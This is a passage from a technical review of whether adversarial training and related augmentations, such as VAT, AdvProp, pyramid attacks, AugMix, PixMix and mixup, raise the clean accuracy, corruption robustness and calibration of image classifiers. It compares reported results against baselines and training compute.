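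One step of power iteration was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one step, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues concluded that the largest eigenvalue must have been much larger than the second largest, and warned that this may not hold for other data or networks. With one step, VAT takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

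### Results with few labels

With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, VAT lowered test error from 6.67% to 5.81%, and random perturbations lowered it to 6.30%. Better network designs made a bigger difference, since DenseNet had already reached 3.46% without VAT.

The choice of direction mattered much more when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled digits from MNIST, random perturbations gave an error of 6.81% and VAT gave 1.36%. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the errors were 18.56% and 14.87%. With 1,000 labels from SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, they were 8.41% and 6.83%. Extra computation does not seem to explain the advantage. On fully labelled MNIST, averaging nine random perturbations per update still did worse than VAT with a single perturbation.

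On CIFAR-10, the value of $\varepsilon$ that worked best produced images that Miyato and colleagues described as "on the verge of total corruption". The best perturbation budget for accuracy can therefore be much larger than the budget for an imperceptible attack.

They obtained their best results by adding random image shifts and flips and a further penalty, entropy minimization, which rewards confident predictions. The error rates fell to 10.55% on CIFAR-10 and 3.86% on SVHN, lower than for the competing methods they listed. But they did not report the error rate of the same network trained on the labelled images alone, so the total gain from unlabelled data is unknown.

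Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, supplied that baseline. They built every method into the same network and gave each one, including training on labels alone, 1,000 trials to find good settings. Three of the competitors use no attacker. Pseudo-labelling treats the network's confident guesses as labels, the Π-model penalizes differences between predictions under random changes, and Mean Teacher trains the network to agree with a running average of its earlier versions. The test errors were:

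| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| VAT with entropy minimization | 13.13% | 5.35% |

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) cut the error by about a third on CIFAR-10 and by more than half on SVHN, compared with a well-tuned baseline. This is the best evidence from the period that an idea from adversarial robustness improved ordinary accuracy. However, only part of the gain comes from the adversarial perturbations, since Mean Teacher did equally well on SVHN without them.

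Other approaches could match VAT on CIFAR-10 without unlabelled images. A larger network with strong regularization had an error of 13.4% when trained on only the 4,000 labelled images. The original network reached 12.09% when Oliver and colleagues pretrained it on ImageNet, and 12.91% when they removed the ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10 classes. Pretraining did not work convincingly for SVHN, whose house numbers look little like ImageNet photographs.

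The same study shows how much a weak baseline can inflate a gain. In the original results for one version of the Π-model, CIFAR-10 error fell by more than 22 points, from 34.85% to 12.36%. With a tuned baseline, Oliver and colleagues found a gain of less than four points. They also found that adding unlabelled images from classes not in the labelled data could make a network perform worse than using no unlabelled images. They considered the usual way of tuning these methods unrealistic, because SVHN experiments commonly used 1,000 labels for training but some 7,000 for choosing settings. With only 100 labels for choosing settings, Oliver and colleagues could not reliably tell the methods apart.

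### Lower clean accuracy on ImageNet and with stronger attacks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, where it no longer improved accuracy on clean images. They trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on batches of 32 images, half of them adversarial. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, and from 78.7% to 78.1% in a deeper version of the network.

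The loss in clean accuracy depended on the share of adversarial images in each batch. With four in a batch of 32, clean accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 78.2% for ordinary training in the same experiment, a difference well within sampling error. When all 32 were adversarial, it was 76.3%. No share of adversarial images clearly improved clean accuracy.

The type of attack also affected clean accuracy. In a comparison at an earlier point in training, clean accuracy was 76.8% with ordinary training, 76.5% or 76.6% with random noise, and only 74.9% with the fast gradient sign method. Kurakin and colleagues found that this method had a side effect they called label leaking. Because the attack uses the correct label in a simple and predictable way, the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. One network trained this way classified 86% to 89% of altered images correctly, but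 only 76.6% of clean ones. For their main experiments, they switched to a one-step attack that doesn't use the correct label and instead pushes the image towards the class the network gives the lowest probability.

They suggested that adversarial training had helped on small datasets because overfitting was the main problem there. Networks for ImageNet still make many mistakes on their training images, so a regularizer can lose more accuracy by hindering the fit than it gains by reducing overfitting. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. When Kurakin and colleagues switched off dropout or label smoothing (training with slightly softened labels) in these networks, clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points, so those regularizers evidently still helped on ImageNet even though adversarial training did not.

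Mądry and colleagues then trained for robustness alone, dropping the clean half of the loss and using only images from the multi-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by about eight points for their wide network and by over 13 points for a narrower one, from 92.7% to 79.4%. Training the wide network with the fast gradient sign method lowered clean accuracy by only about five points, but its robust accuracy against PGD was zero. PGD training lowered clean accuracy even on MNIST, from 99.2% to 98.8%. This does not contradict the 2014 result, since the network, attack, budget and loss were all different, but it shows that the version of adversarial training that works as a defence can lower accuracy on the same dataset where a milder version had raised it.

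Researchers working on the defence have since mostly tried to recover the lost accuracy. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, for example, changes the training labels and achieves higher clean and robust accuracy than related methods.

The small experiments are good evidence that a network with too little labelled data can generalize better if training smooths its predictions in the directions where they are most sensitive. But they provide only weak evidence about general AI capabilities, because more labels, a better network or pretraining also make up for the missing information. The ImageNet results suggest that the benefit fades as those alternatives become available.

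### Low-label uses in 2025 and 2026

Pretraining has since replaced VAT for many of the problems where VAT did best. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) tested image models pretrained on very large datasets. Across 12 settings, adapting these models with a few labelled images per class could match or beat semi-supervised methods that also used many unlabelled images. Seven years earlier, Oliver and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10 with far less pretraining.

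VAT is still used in specialized fields. Sweeney, Krone-Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Lensed Quasar Detection*, used it to search for lensed quasars, which are distant, very bright objects that appear as several images because a galaxy in front of them bends their light. Astronomers know of only about 650, including unpublished ones, and confirming another can take hours on a large telescope, but there are millions of unlabelled images of quasars. A network trained with VAT was one of the two most successful models. The other used an autoencoder, which learns to compress images and doesn't use adversarial perturbations.

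*CPDA* (2026) uses VAT as a supporting part of a larger method for adapting time-series classifiers to a new source of data. Because the new data has no labels, the classifier has to learn partly from its own predictions. The VAT penalty keeps predictions stable around each example, which reduces the harm from wrong ones.

Adversarial training with labels also still has such uses. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, training against attacks on either a network's final output or its internal representation produced gains. Internet photographs are much easier to collect and label than lensed quasars, and large pretrained models were trained on far more of them, so these uses are weak evidence about whether adversarial regularization would help a leading general-purpose model.

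## ImageNet experiments with adversarial examples as extra training data

Kurakin and colleagues had found that training on adversarial examples reduced accuracy on ImageNet. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, a method that increases accuracy by using adversarial images as additional training data but normalizing them separately from clean ones. AdvProp set a record for ImageNet models trained without outside data, and several other methods followed. Their gains in clean accuracy range from zero to about two percentage points, and they usually require several times as much training compute.

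### Distribution mismatch and batch normalization

Xie and colleagues suspected that adversarial training had lowered accuracy because clean and adversarial images come from different distributions. They first tested this on EfficientNets, a family of image networks ranging in size from B0 to B7. B3 had a clean accuracy of 81.7% with ordinary training and 78.2% when trained only on PGD images with a budget of 4 brightness levels. Training it on adversarial images for 175 epochs (passes through the training data) and then finishing on clean ones brought accuracy back up to 81.5%. With the same schedule, B7 reached 84.8%, slightly above the 84.5% from ordinary training, so the larger network had evidently learned something useful from the adversarial images.

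The researchers then looked for a way to learn from both kinds of image at once, and focused on batch normalization. Most image networks of the time had layers that rescale each internal feature $h$ using the current batch of images:

$$\mathrm{BN}(h) = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the batch, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$. At test time, the layer uses running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from training.

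Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. A typical clean image then gets a normalized value of about −0.7, instead of the 0 it would get in a clean batch.

AdvProp adds a second set of these layers, the auxiliary batch norm, for adversarial images only. If $\theta$ stands for the shared weights, $\phi$ for the main normalization layers and $\phi'$ for the auxiliary ones, the objective is

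$$\min_{\theta,\phi,\phi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta,\phi,x,y) + \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\phi',x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The goal is a low loss on each clean image and on its adversarial copy, with each kind passing through its own normalization layers. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Attack the network through the auxiliary layers, usually with PGD, to make an adversarial copy of each image.
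3. Compute the loss on the clean images through the main layers.
4. Compute the loss on the adversarial copies through the auxiliary layers.
5. Add the two losses and update the shared weights and both sets of normalization layers.

After training, the developer discards the auxiliary layers, so the finished model costs no more to run than an ordinary one.

### Gains on large networks

AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%, which is about 350 more correct answers on the 50,000 validation images. It raised the accuracy of the larger B8 from 84.8% to 85.5%, slightly better than a model with 9.4 times as many parameters pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

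The gains grew with model size, from at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than B4 to at least 0.6 points for those larger than B4. Small networks also did better when trained with weaker attacks. B0 reached 77.6% with an attack budget of 1, 77.3% with ordinary training, and 77.1% with an attack budget of 4. Xie and colleagues chose the best attack for each network on the same validation images they used to report accuracy. This selection could account for much of the gain on B0, but not on B7, which scored at least 85.0% with every attack they tried.

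Accuracy on unusual images improved much more. B7's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 59.4 to 52.9, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 37.7% to 44.7%.

### Evidence for and against the mismatch explanation

If mismatched statistics cause the harm, separate normalization should help most in networks where the statistics of clean and adversarial images differ most. One measure of that difference is the drop in accuracy when clean test images pass through the auxiliary normalization layers, which was 3.4 points in B0 and 1.9 in B7. AdvProp's advantage over ordinary mixed adversarial training, which uses a single set of normalization layers, was also larger in B0 (0.9 points) than in B7 (0.1 points).

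The auxiliary layers contributed little to the headline result, since ordinary mixed adversarial training had already taken B7 to 85.1%. Most of the gain came from a large network and a weak attack, which could change pixels by up to 4 brightness levels, compared with 16 in earlier ImageNet studies. The auxiliary layers mattered more when the attack allowed changes of up to 6 levels. AdvProp then reached 85.3%, while ordinary adversarial training fell to 85.0%. They also helped on the unusual images in ImageNet-A, where B7 reached 44.7% with AdvProp and 40.4% with ordinary adversarial training.

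ResNets gained accuracy from adversarial examples only with the auxiliary layers. Ordinary adversarial training cut ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.2 points from 76.7%, while AdvProp added 0.4. Even the large ResNet-200 lost 1.4 points with ordinary adversarial training and gained 0.8 with AdvProp, so size alone does not explain why B7 did not lose accuracy with mixed batches. Xie and colleagues suggest that network design matters, but they also trained their EfficientNets with a different optimizer and stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images), so the cause is unclear.

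The details of the attack hardly affected accuracy. B7 scored 85.2% when the attack started from the original image instead of a random point nearby, and 85.3% when the attack did not project back to the budget. None of these ablations replaced the attack with random noise, so they do not show that the changes to the images had to be adversarial.

### AutoAugment as a rival

AutoAugment is a data augmentation policy, found by automated search, that includes changes such as rotation and shearing. Once the policy is found, using it requires no attack or extra gradients. With basic preprocessing, B7 reached an accuracy of 84.0%. AutoAugment raised this by 0.5 points, AdvProp by 0.9, and the two together by 1.2. AdvProp therefore added 0.7 points on top of AutoAugment, less than the 0.9 it added alone, which suggests that the two methods partly correct the same weakness.

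For B0, AutoAugment alone added 0.5 points and the combination only 0.3, so AdvProp at this attack strength made the better-augmented network slightly worse.

### The cost of AdvProp

Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Fast AdvProp* that AdvProp with a $K$-step attack takes $K+2$ times as much compute as ordinary training, because it trains on two versions of each image and must also generate the adversarial one. B7 reached 85.2% accuracy with a five-step attack, which takes seven times the compute. Xie and colleagues did not give their baseline networks the same extra compute.

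Mei and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with different budgets. The last row of this table is their ordinary ResNet-101, a larger network that needs about twice as much computation per image:

| Network and training | Training computation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 1× | 76.2% |
| ResNet-50, AdvProp with five-step attack | 7× | 77.0% |
| The same, with a seventh of the epochs | 1× | 66.8% |
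| ResNet-50, AdvProp with one-step attack | 3× | 77.5% |
| The same, with a third of the epochs | 1× | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50, Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% |
| ResNet-101, ordinary | about 2× | 77.8% |

Cutting AdvProp to 15 epochs is a harsh way of matching computation, because almost any network would be undertrained by then. The comparison with ResNet-101 is more informative, and it shows that a developer with two or three times the computation would have got higher accuracy from a larger ordinary network than from AdvProp.

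For the largest EfficientNets, AdvProp may be a better choice than scaling up further. Scaling B7 up to B8 raised ordinary accuracy by only 0.3 points, less than half of what AdvProp added to B7. AdvProp is also more attractive if running the finished model takes more computation than training it. B6 with AdvProp beat ordinary B7 by 0.3 points with about half the computation per image, although training it would have taken roughly three and a half times as much computation as training ordinary B7.

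Fast AdvProp, the version of AdvProp that takes no more compute than ordinary training, attacks only a fifth of the images in each batch and uses a single attack step. If $p$ is the share of images attacked and $K$ is the number of attack steps, each epoch takes $1 + pK$ times the compute of ordinary training, or 1.2 times with these settings. The method also uses the gradients from the attack to update the weights, and it trains for 87 epochs instead of 105 to offset the extra compute.

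At first, reusing the gradients let the network use information about the labels that leaked through the batch statistics. As a result, its training accuracy was 88.0% on adversarial images but only 73.3% on clean ones. Shuffling the adversarial images between processors before normalizing them solved this problem.

The gain was 0.3 points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and zero on ResNet-101. With Mixup and CutMix, augmentation methods that combine pairs of training images, Mei and colleagues describe clean accuracy as comparable. The gain with matched compute is therefore very small, though robustness to corruptions improved throughout.

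### MaxUp and the worst of several random changes

A cheaper way to find difficult versions of an image is to try a few at random. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, make $m$ randomly altered copies $x'_1, \dots, x'_m$ of each training image and train only on the one with the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{i \le m} L(\theta, x'_i, y)\Big]$$

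They designed the method for clean accuracy and describe it as a lightweight variant of adversarial training. Their theorem shows the connection. If the changes are Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected loss is approximately

$$L(\theta,x,y) + c_{m,\sigma}\,\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\rVert_2 ,$$

where $c_{m,\sigma}$ grows in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\log m}$. This is the same kind of gradient penalty that adversarial training imposes. The penalty is zero with one copy, or if training averages the loss over several. The worst of four copies, however, gives a penalty of about $1.03\,\sigma$ times the length of the gradient, and the worst of 20 gives about $1.87\,\sigma$.

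In the ImageNet experiments, the random changes came from CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. The theorem does not cover such changes. Training on the worst of four raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 78.6% to 78.9% and ResNet-101's from 79.83% to 80.26%. Five more epochs of training this way brought an already trained variant of B8 to 85.80%, a new record without outside data, compared with 85.57% for CutMix alone.

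Four forward passes and one backward pass take about twice the computation of an ordinary update, because a backward pass usually takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Gong and colleagues regard the extra computation as slight because only the worst copy needs a backward pass. They did not report results for ordinary CutMix training with the same total computation.

### Pyramid attacks on vision transformers

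Vision transformers (ViTs) split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. They have no batch normalization, so AdvProp does not carry over directly. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, changed the attack instead. An attacker who can alter every pixel freely may destroy the object if the budget is large, whereas a change in brightness can be large and leave the object recognizable. They therefore combined perturbations at several scales:

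$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x + \sum_{s\in\{32,16,1\}} m_s\,\mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}(\delta_s)\Big), \qquad m_{32}=20,\quad m_{16}=10,\quad m_1=1$$

All pixels in a square tile of side $s$ share one value of $\delta_s$ per colour channel, and the outer clip keeps the image within the normal brightness range. When $\varepsilon$ is 6 brightness levels, the attack can shift a 32-by-32 tile by up to 120 levels, a 16-by-16 tile by up to 60, and a single pixel by up to 6.

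With a standard ViT, ViT-B/16, they obtained these clean accuracies:

| Training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with strong augmentation | 79.92% |
| Random pixel changes | 79.72% |
| Random pyramid changes | 80.06% |
| Pixel attack | 80.42% |
| Pyramid attack | 81.71% |

The comparison with random changes shows that most of the gain came from the attack, which the AdvProp ablations could not establish. The result also depended on how dropout was applied. Herrmann and colleagues switched off the same random units for a clean image and its adversarial copy. When they used dropout only on the clean images, accuracy with the pyramid attack fell to 79.43%, below that of ordinary training. AdvProp improves accuracy by treating clean and adversarial images differently, but here treating them alike helped, so the mismatch explanation needs to cover more than batch statistics.

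Training with the five-step attack again takes about seven times as much compute. Herrmann and colleagues report that training the ordinary ViT-B/16 for longer did not improve it. This partly answers the objection that the gains come from extra compute, but a larger ordinary model might still have done better.

Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, repeated the experiment with a smaller transformer, ViT-S. With weak augmentation, the pyramid attack raised accuracy from 72.90% to as much as 74.80%. With strong augmentation, it raised accuracy from 79.85% to 80.19% at best, and training took 61.8 hours instead of 12.7. Strong augmentation alone added almost seven points in the same 12.7 hours. The smaller gain may partly reflect the smaller model, but the attack helped less when augmentation was strong, which suggests that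 it largely duplicates the effect of good augmentation.

Their own method learns a single perturbation for the entire dataset, which takes about twice the time of ordinary training. It reached 80.28% accuracy, although its attack was much weaker than one tailored to each image. Without the pyramid structure, the shared perturbation slightly lowered accuracy, and training without clean images lowered it by 1.76 points. These gains evidently don't require a strong worst-case attack. Large, structured changes that leave the object recognizable seem to matter more.

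### Discrete adversarial training

Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial training helps accuracy when the altered images remain realistic. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to ImageNet. It used VQGAN, an image generator that encodes a picture as a grid of entries from a fixed codebook and rebuilds the picture from them. The method rebuilds each training image, computes the gradient of the loss at the rebuilt version, takes one step in that direction from the original image, and passes the result through VQGAN again. The network trains on the final picture, in which the attack has changed some of the codebook entries.

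Accuracy rose from 76.13% to 76.52% on ResNet-50 and from 79.91% to 81.46% on ViT-B/16. In the same comparison, AdvProp lowered ViT-B/16 accuracy to 79.54% and Fast AdvProp to 79.02%, while the pyramid attack raised it to 81.68%.

The attack may not have caused the gain in clean accuracy. When Mao and colleagues set the attack strength to zero and trained on images rebuilt by VQGAN, clean accuracy was still high but robustness fell. In that case the rebuilt images worked as ordinary data augmentation.

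Pretraining reduced the benefit of both transformer methods. The pyramid attack added 1.8 points to ViT-B/16 trained on the standard ImageNet data, but 0.9 points (84.42% to 85.35%) when the model was pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K. Discrete adversarial training added 0.12 points (86.90% to 87.02%) to a very large transformer pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images. Model size is unlikely to explain the smaller gain, because AdvProp's gains grew with model size. A model that has already learned from more varied data probably benefits less from artificial variation.

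### ImageNet accuracy in 2026

The best ImageNet models have long since passed these results. Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) ranks a fine-tuned version of CoCa first, at 91.0% accuracy. OpenCodePapers' leaderboard *image classification on imagenet* lists several models from papers of 2020 to 2023 between 90% and 91%. These models used far more data than AdvProp did for its 85.5% record, so the difference does not reflect training methods alone. Neither CoCa, which learned from captioned images, nor Model soups, which reached 90.94% by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models, depends on adversarial images.

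Gains of a few tenths of a point also mean less than they once did. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues) argues that ordinary accuracy is not enough to measure further progress because many labels are wrong or ambiguous. With improved labels, the best models exceed 95% accuracy. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, 2026) finds that the measured accuracy of models that handle both text and images depends heavily on the labels and on how researchers run the test.

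Much current work instead trains a general-purpose image encoder, freezes it, and fits a single linear layer to its outputs to predict the ImageNet classes. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a record 89.3% accuracy on this test, using industry-scale data. Among smaller encoders, *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports 83.56% for DINOv3 and 81.95% for SigLIP2. These encoders are useful because they learned from very large image collections, and their standard training recipes do not include adversarial images.

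Chiang and colleagues said that AdvProp and pyramid training are not part of standard pipelines because they take too much compute. No leading image model is known to owe its accuracy to these methods, but companies seldom publish full training recipes for their largest commercial models, so some may use the methods privately.

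## Experiments with corrupted and mixed training images

AdvProp and similar methods use much of their extra computation to search for a change to each image that worsens the model's prediction. Fog, blur and camera noise do not adapt to the model, so researchers working on corruption robustness have mostly altered training images at random, which takes much less computation. Some of these augmentations also raised ImageNet accuracy by a percentage point or more, while others lowered it.

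### AugMix

A network trained on one kind of blur or noise tends to learn that kind and still fail on others. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, therefore trained networks on a wide variety of distortions, leaving out every operation that overlapped with a corruption in ImageNet-C. AugMix processes each training image as follows:

1. Draw three random chains of one to three operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of brightness levels.
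2. Apply each chain separately to the original image.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and use them to average the three results.
4. Draw a random number $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend a share $m$ of the original with a share $1-m$ of the average.
5. Repeat the whole process to get a second altered version.

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $m$ is 0.4, the final image is 40% original, with 30%, 18% and 12% coming from the three chains. Blending adds variety while keeping the object recognizable, whereas a long chain of operations can quickly ruin a picture.

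The network then makes predictions $p$, $p'$ and $p''$ for the original and the two altered versions. Training minimizes

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\Vert\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p''\,\Vert\,M)\Big],$$

where $M$ is the average of the three predictions. The second term, the consistency loss, is zero when all three agree. It resembles the penalty in virtual adversarial training, but the changes are random instead of worst-case.

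AugMix cut the average error of four CIFAR-10 networks from 29.0% to 12.5% on corrupted images and from 5.4% to 5.1% on clean images. PGD training lowered the error on corrupted images only to 27.2% and raised the error on clean images to 17.3%. In one of the networks, random chains of image operations alone lowered the error on corrupted images from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 11.2%.

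With AugMix, ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 77.6%, and its mean corruption error fell from 80.6 to 68.4. But the AugMix network trained for 180 epochs, and the method's consistency loss requires three passes through the network for each image. If the ordinary network trained for the standard 90 epochs, AugMix used about six times as much computation.

### DeepAugment, Patch Gaussian and PixMix

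DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through a damaged neural network. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) used one network designed for image compression and another designed to increase resolution. They randomly zeroed, negated or transposed some of the weights and altered the signals between layers, so that each network returned a distorted picture of the same object. Training on the original images and both distorted sets raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 76.7% and lowered its corruption error from 76.7 to 60.4. A variant called Noise2Net uses a network with random weights that change with every batch.

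Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, combined two older augmentations. Cutout, which blanks out a random square, raised a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 96.2% to 96.8% but did not make it more robust to corruptions. Random noise over the whole image made the network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy to 94.1%. Patch Gaussian, which adds strong noise only inside a random square, raised clean accuracy to 96.6% and lowered corruption error by a fifth.

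Training with noise over the whole image seems to make a network ignore fine detail, some of which helps to identify objects. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested this by adding patterns ranging from coarse to fine to images and measuring how strongly the networks responded. Networks trained with Patch Gaussian still used fine detail in their early layers, but their final predictions were less sensitive to fine-grained noise.

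The method also improved object detection, raising average precision on the COCO benchmark from 33.2 to 34.2. On ImageNet, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.4% to 76.0%. The researchers had looked for the most robust model with at least 76.0% accuracy, so settings chosen for accuracy alone might have avoided the loss.

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes training images with complex pictures that belong to no class. The pictures are 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular parts of a network. Each training image goes through up to four rounds of mixing. Each round adds or multiplies in one of these pictures or an altered copy of the training image, and the label stays the same.

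The fractals and visualizations improved robustness without improving clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, mixing each image only with altered copies of itself gave an error of 19.9% on clean images and 34.1% on corrupted images. With the fractals and visualizations added, the errors were 20.3% and 30.5%.

### Calibration and a comparison with one baseline

A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so it should be correct on 70% of the predictions to which it assigns 70% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence. As *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) defines it,

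$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{|B_g|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_g)-\mathrm{conf}(B_g)\big|,$$

where $|B_g|$ is the number of predictions in bin $g$, and $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ are their accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. The low-confidence bin has 40 of them, with an average confidence of 40%, and 18 (45%) are right. The high-confidence bin has the other 60, with an average confidence of 90%, and 48 (80%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 points, so the expected calibration error is $0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 10 = 8$ points. The AugMix and PixMix papers instead square the gaps, average them with the same weights and take the square root, so large gaps count for more. In this example, the result is about 8.4 points.

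Good calibration does not require high accuracy, since a model that guesses at random and reports correspondingly low confidence is well calibrated. Temperature scaling can improve calibration with little compute by multiplying all of a model's raw scores by one constant, chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not affect accuracy, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it surprisingly effective.

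*PixMix* compared many augmentations on ImageNet using the same standard ResNet-50. Its anomaly detection score is the probability that a detector ranks a random image from outside the training classes as more anomalous than a random image from within them, so guessing scores 50%. Lower is better in the three error columns.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption error | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted | Anomaly detection |
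|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 78.2 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 79.7% |
| AugMix without consistency loss | 77.2% | 71.0 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 84.2% |
| DeepAugment, resolution network only | 76.5% | 65.4 | 4.5 | 8.4 | 71.7% |
| DeepAugment, Noise2Net | 77.3% | 71.6 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 84.8% |
| PixMix | 77.4% | 65.8 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 85.7% |
| Mixup | 77.3% | 72.7 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 72.2% |
| Cutout | 77.4% | 76.9 | 3.8 | 11.1 | 81.7% |
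| CutMix | 77.1% | 77.8 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 78.4% |
| AutoAugment | 77.6% | 73.8 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 84.4% |

PixMix improved every measure, but Cutout matched its clean accuracy and AutoAugment exceeded it. The comparison may also exaggerate all of the accuracy gains. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained ResNet-50 for 90 more epochs but compared the results with the standard model without fine-tuning. Cutout gained 1.3 points here but lost 0.2 in a comparison by Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, who trained both the Cutout network and the ordinary one for 90 epochs in total.

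### Mixup's effects on accuracy, calibration and anomaly detection

Mixup blends two training examples and their labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, defined the new example as

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

with a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, a cat photo and a dog photo become a double exposure with the label "70% cat, 30% dog". A setting $\alpha$ controls how even the blends tend to be. The researchers wanted to reduce both memorization and sensitivity to adversarial examples, so mixup came partly from concern about robustness.

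Mixup can raise accuracy because the network rarely trains on the same picture twice and has to change its predictions steadily between training examples, which makes individual images harder to memorize. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong, an ordinary network learned almost all of the wrong labels and had a final test error of 16.6%, compared with 6.4% for a network trained with mixup.

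On ImageNet, mixup raised ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.2 points after 90 epochs. After 200 epochs, the gain was 1.5 points, from 76.4% to 77.9%, while the network trained without mixup did no better than it had after 90. Mixup adds very little computation, so its gain holds at equal training compute much more clearly than AugMix's or AdvProp's.

Studies disagree on whether mixup improves calibration. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that it did, but that mixing only the images and giving each blend the label of the nearer image did not bring the same benefit, so the softened labels seem to matter. Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, presented evidence that mixup does not necessarily improve calibration.

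Mixup improves calibration in some experiments and worsens it in others. Much of this conflict could be explained if mixup mainly lowers confidence, which helps overconfident models and hurts the rest. In the *AugMix* experiments on CIFAR-10, mixup halved the calibration error on corrupted images, from 23.0 to 11.4, but more than doubled it on clean ones, from 5.7 to 13.9. The networks were right about 95% of the time on clean images, so they had little overconfidence to correct. In the *PixMix* experiments, mixup lowered calibration error from 14.6 to 10.5 on clean CIFAR-100 images, which are harder to classify.

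*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a small example to show how mixup can make a model underconfident. The input is either −1 or 1, and the label is positive 25% of the time at −1 and 75% of the time at 1. Ordinary logistic regression learns these frequencies exactly. At 0.5, an input that occurs only when mixup blends the two original inputs, the logistic curve gives a probability of 63.4%, but the mixed labels average 62.5%. Training with mixup therefore flattens the curve, and the predicted probability at 1 falls below the true 75%.

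*When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2021) proves, for a simple statistical model, that mixup improves calibration when the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of examples, but can make it worse when there are far fewer dimensions than examples. *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that mixup ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained with mixup, have been less well calibrated than either single mixup networks or ordinary ensembles.

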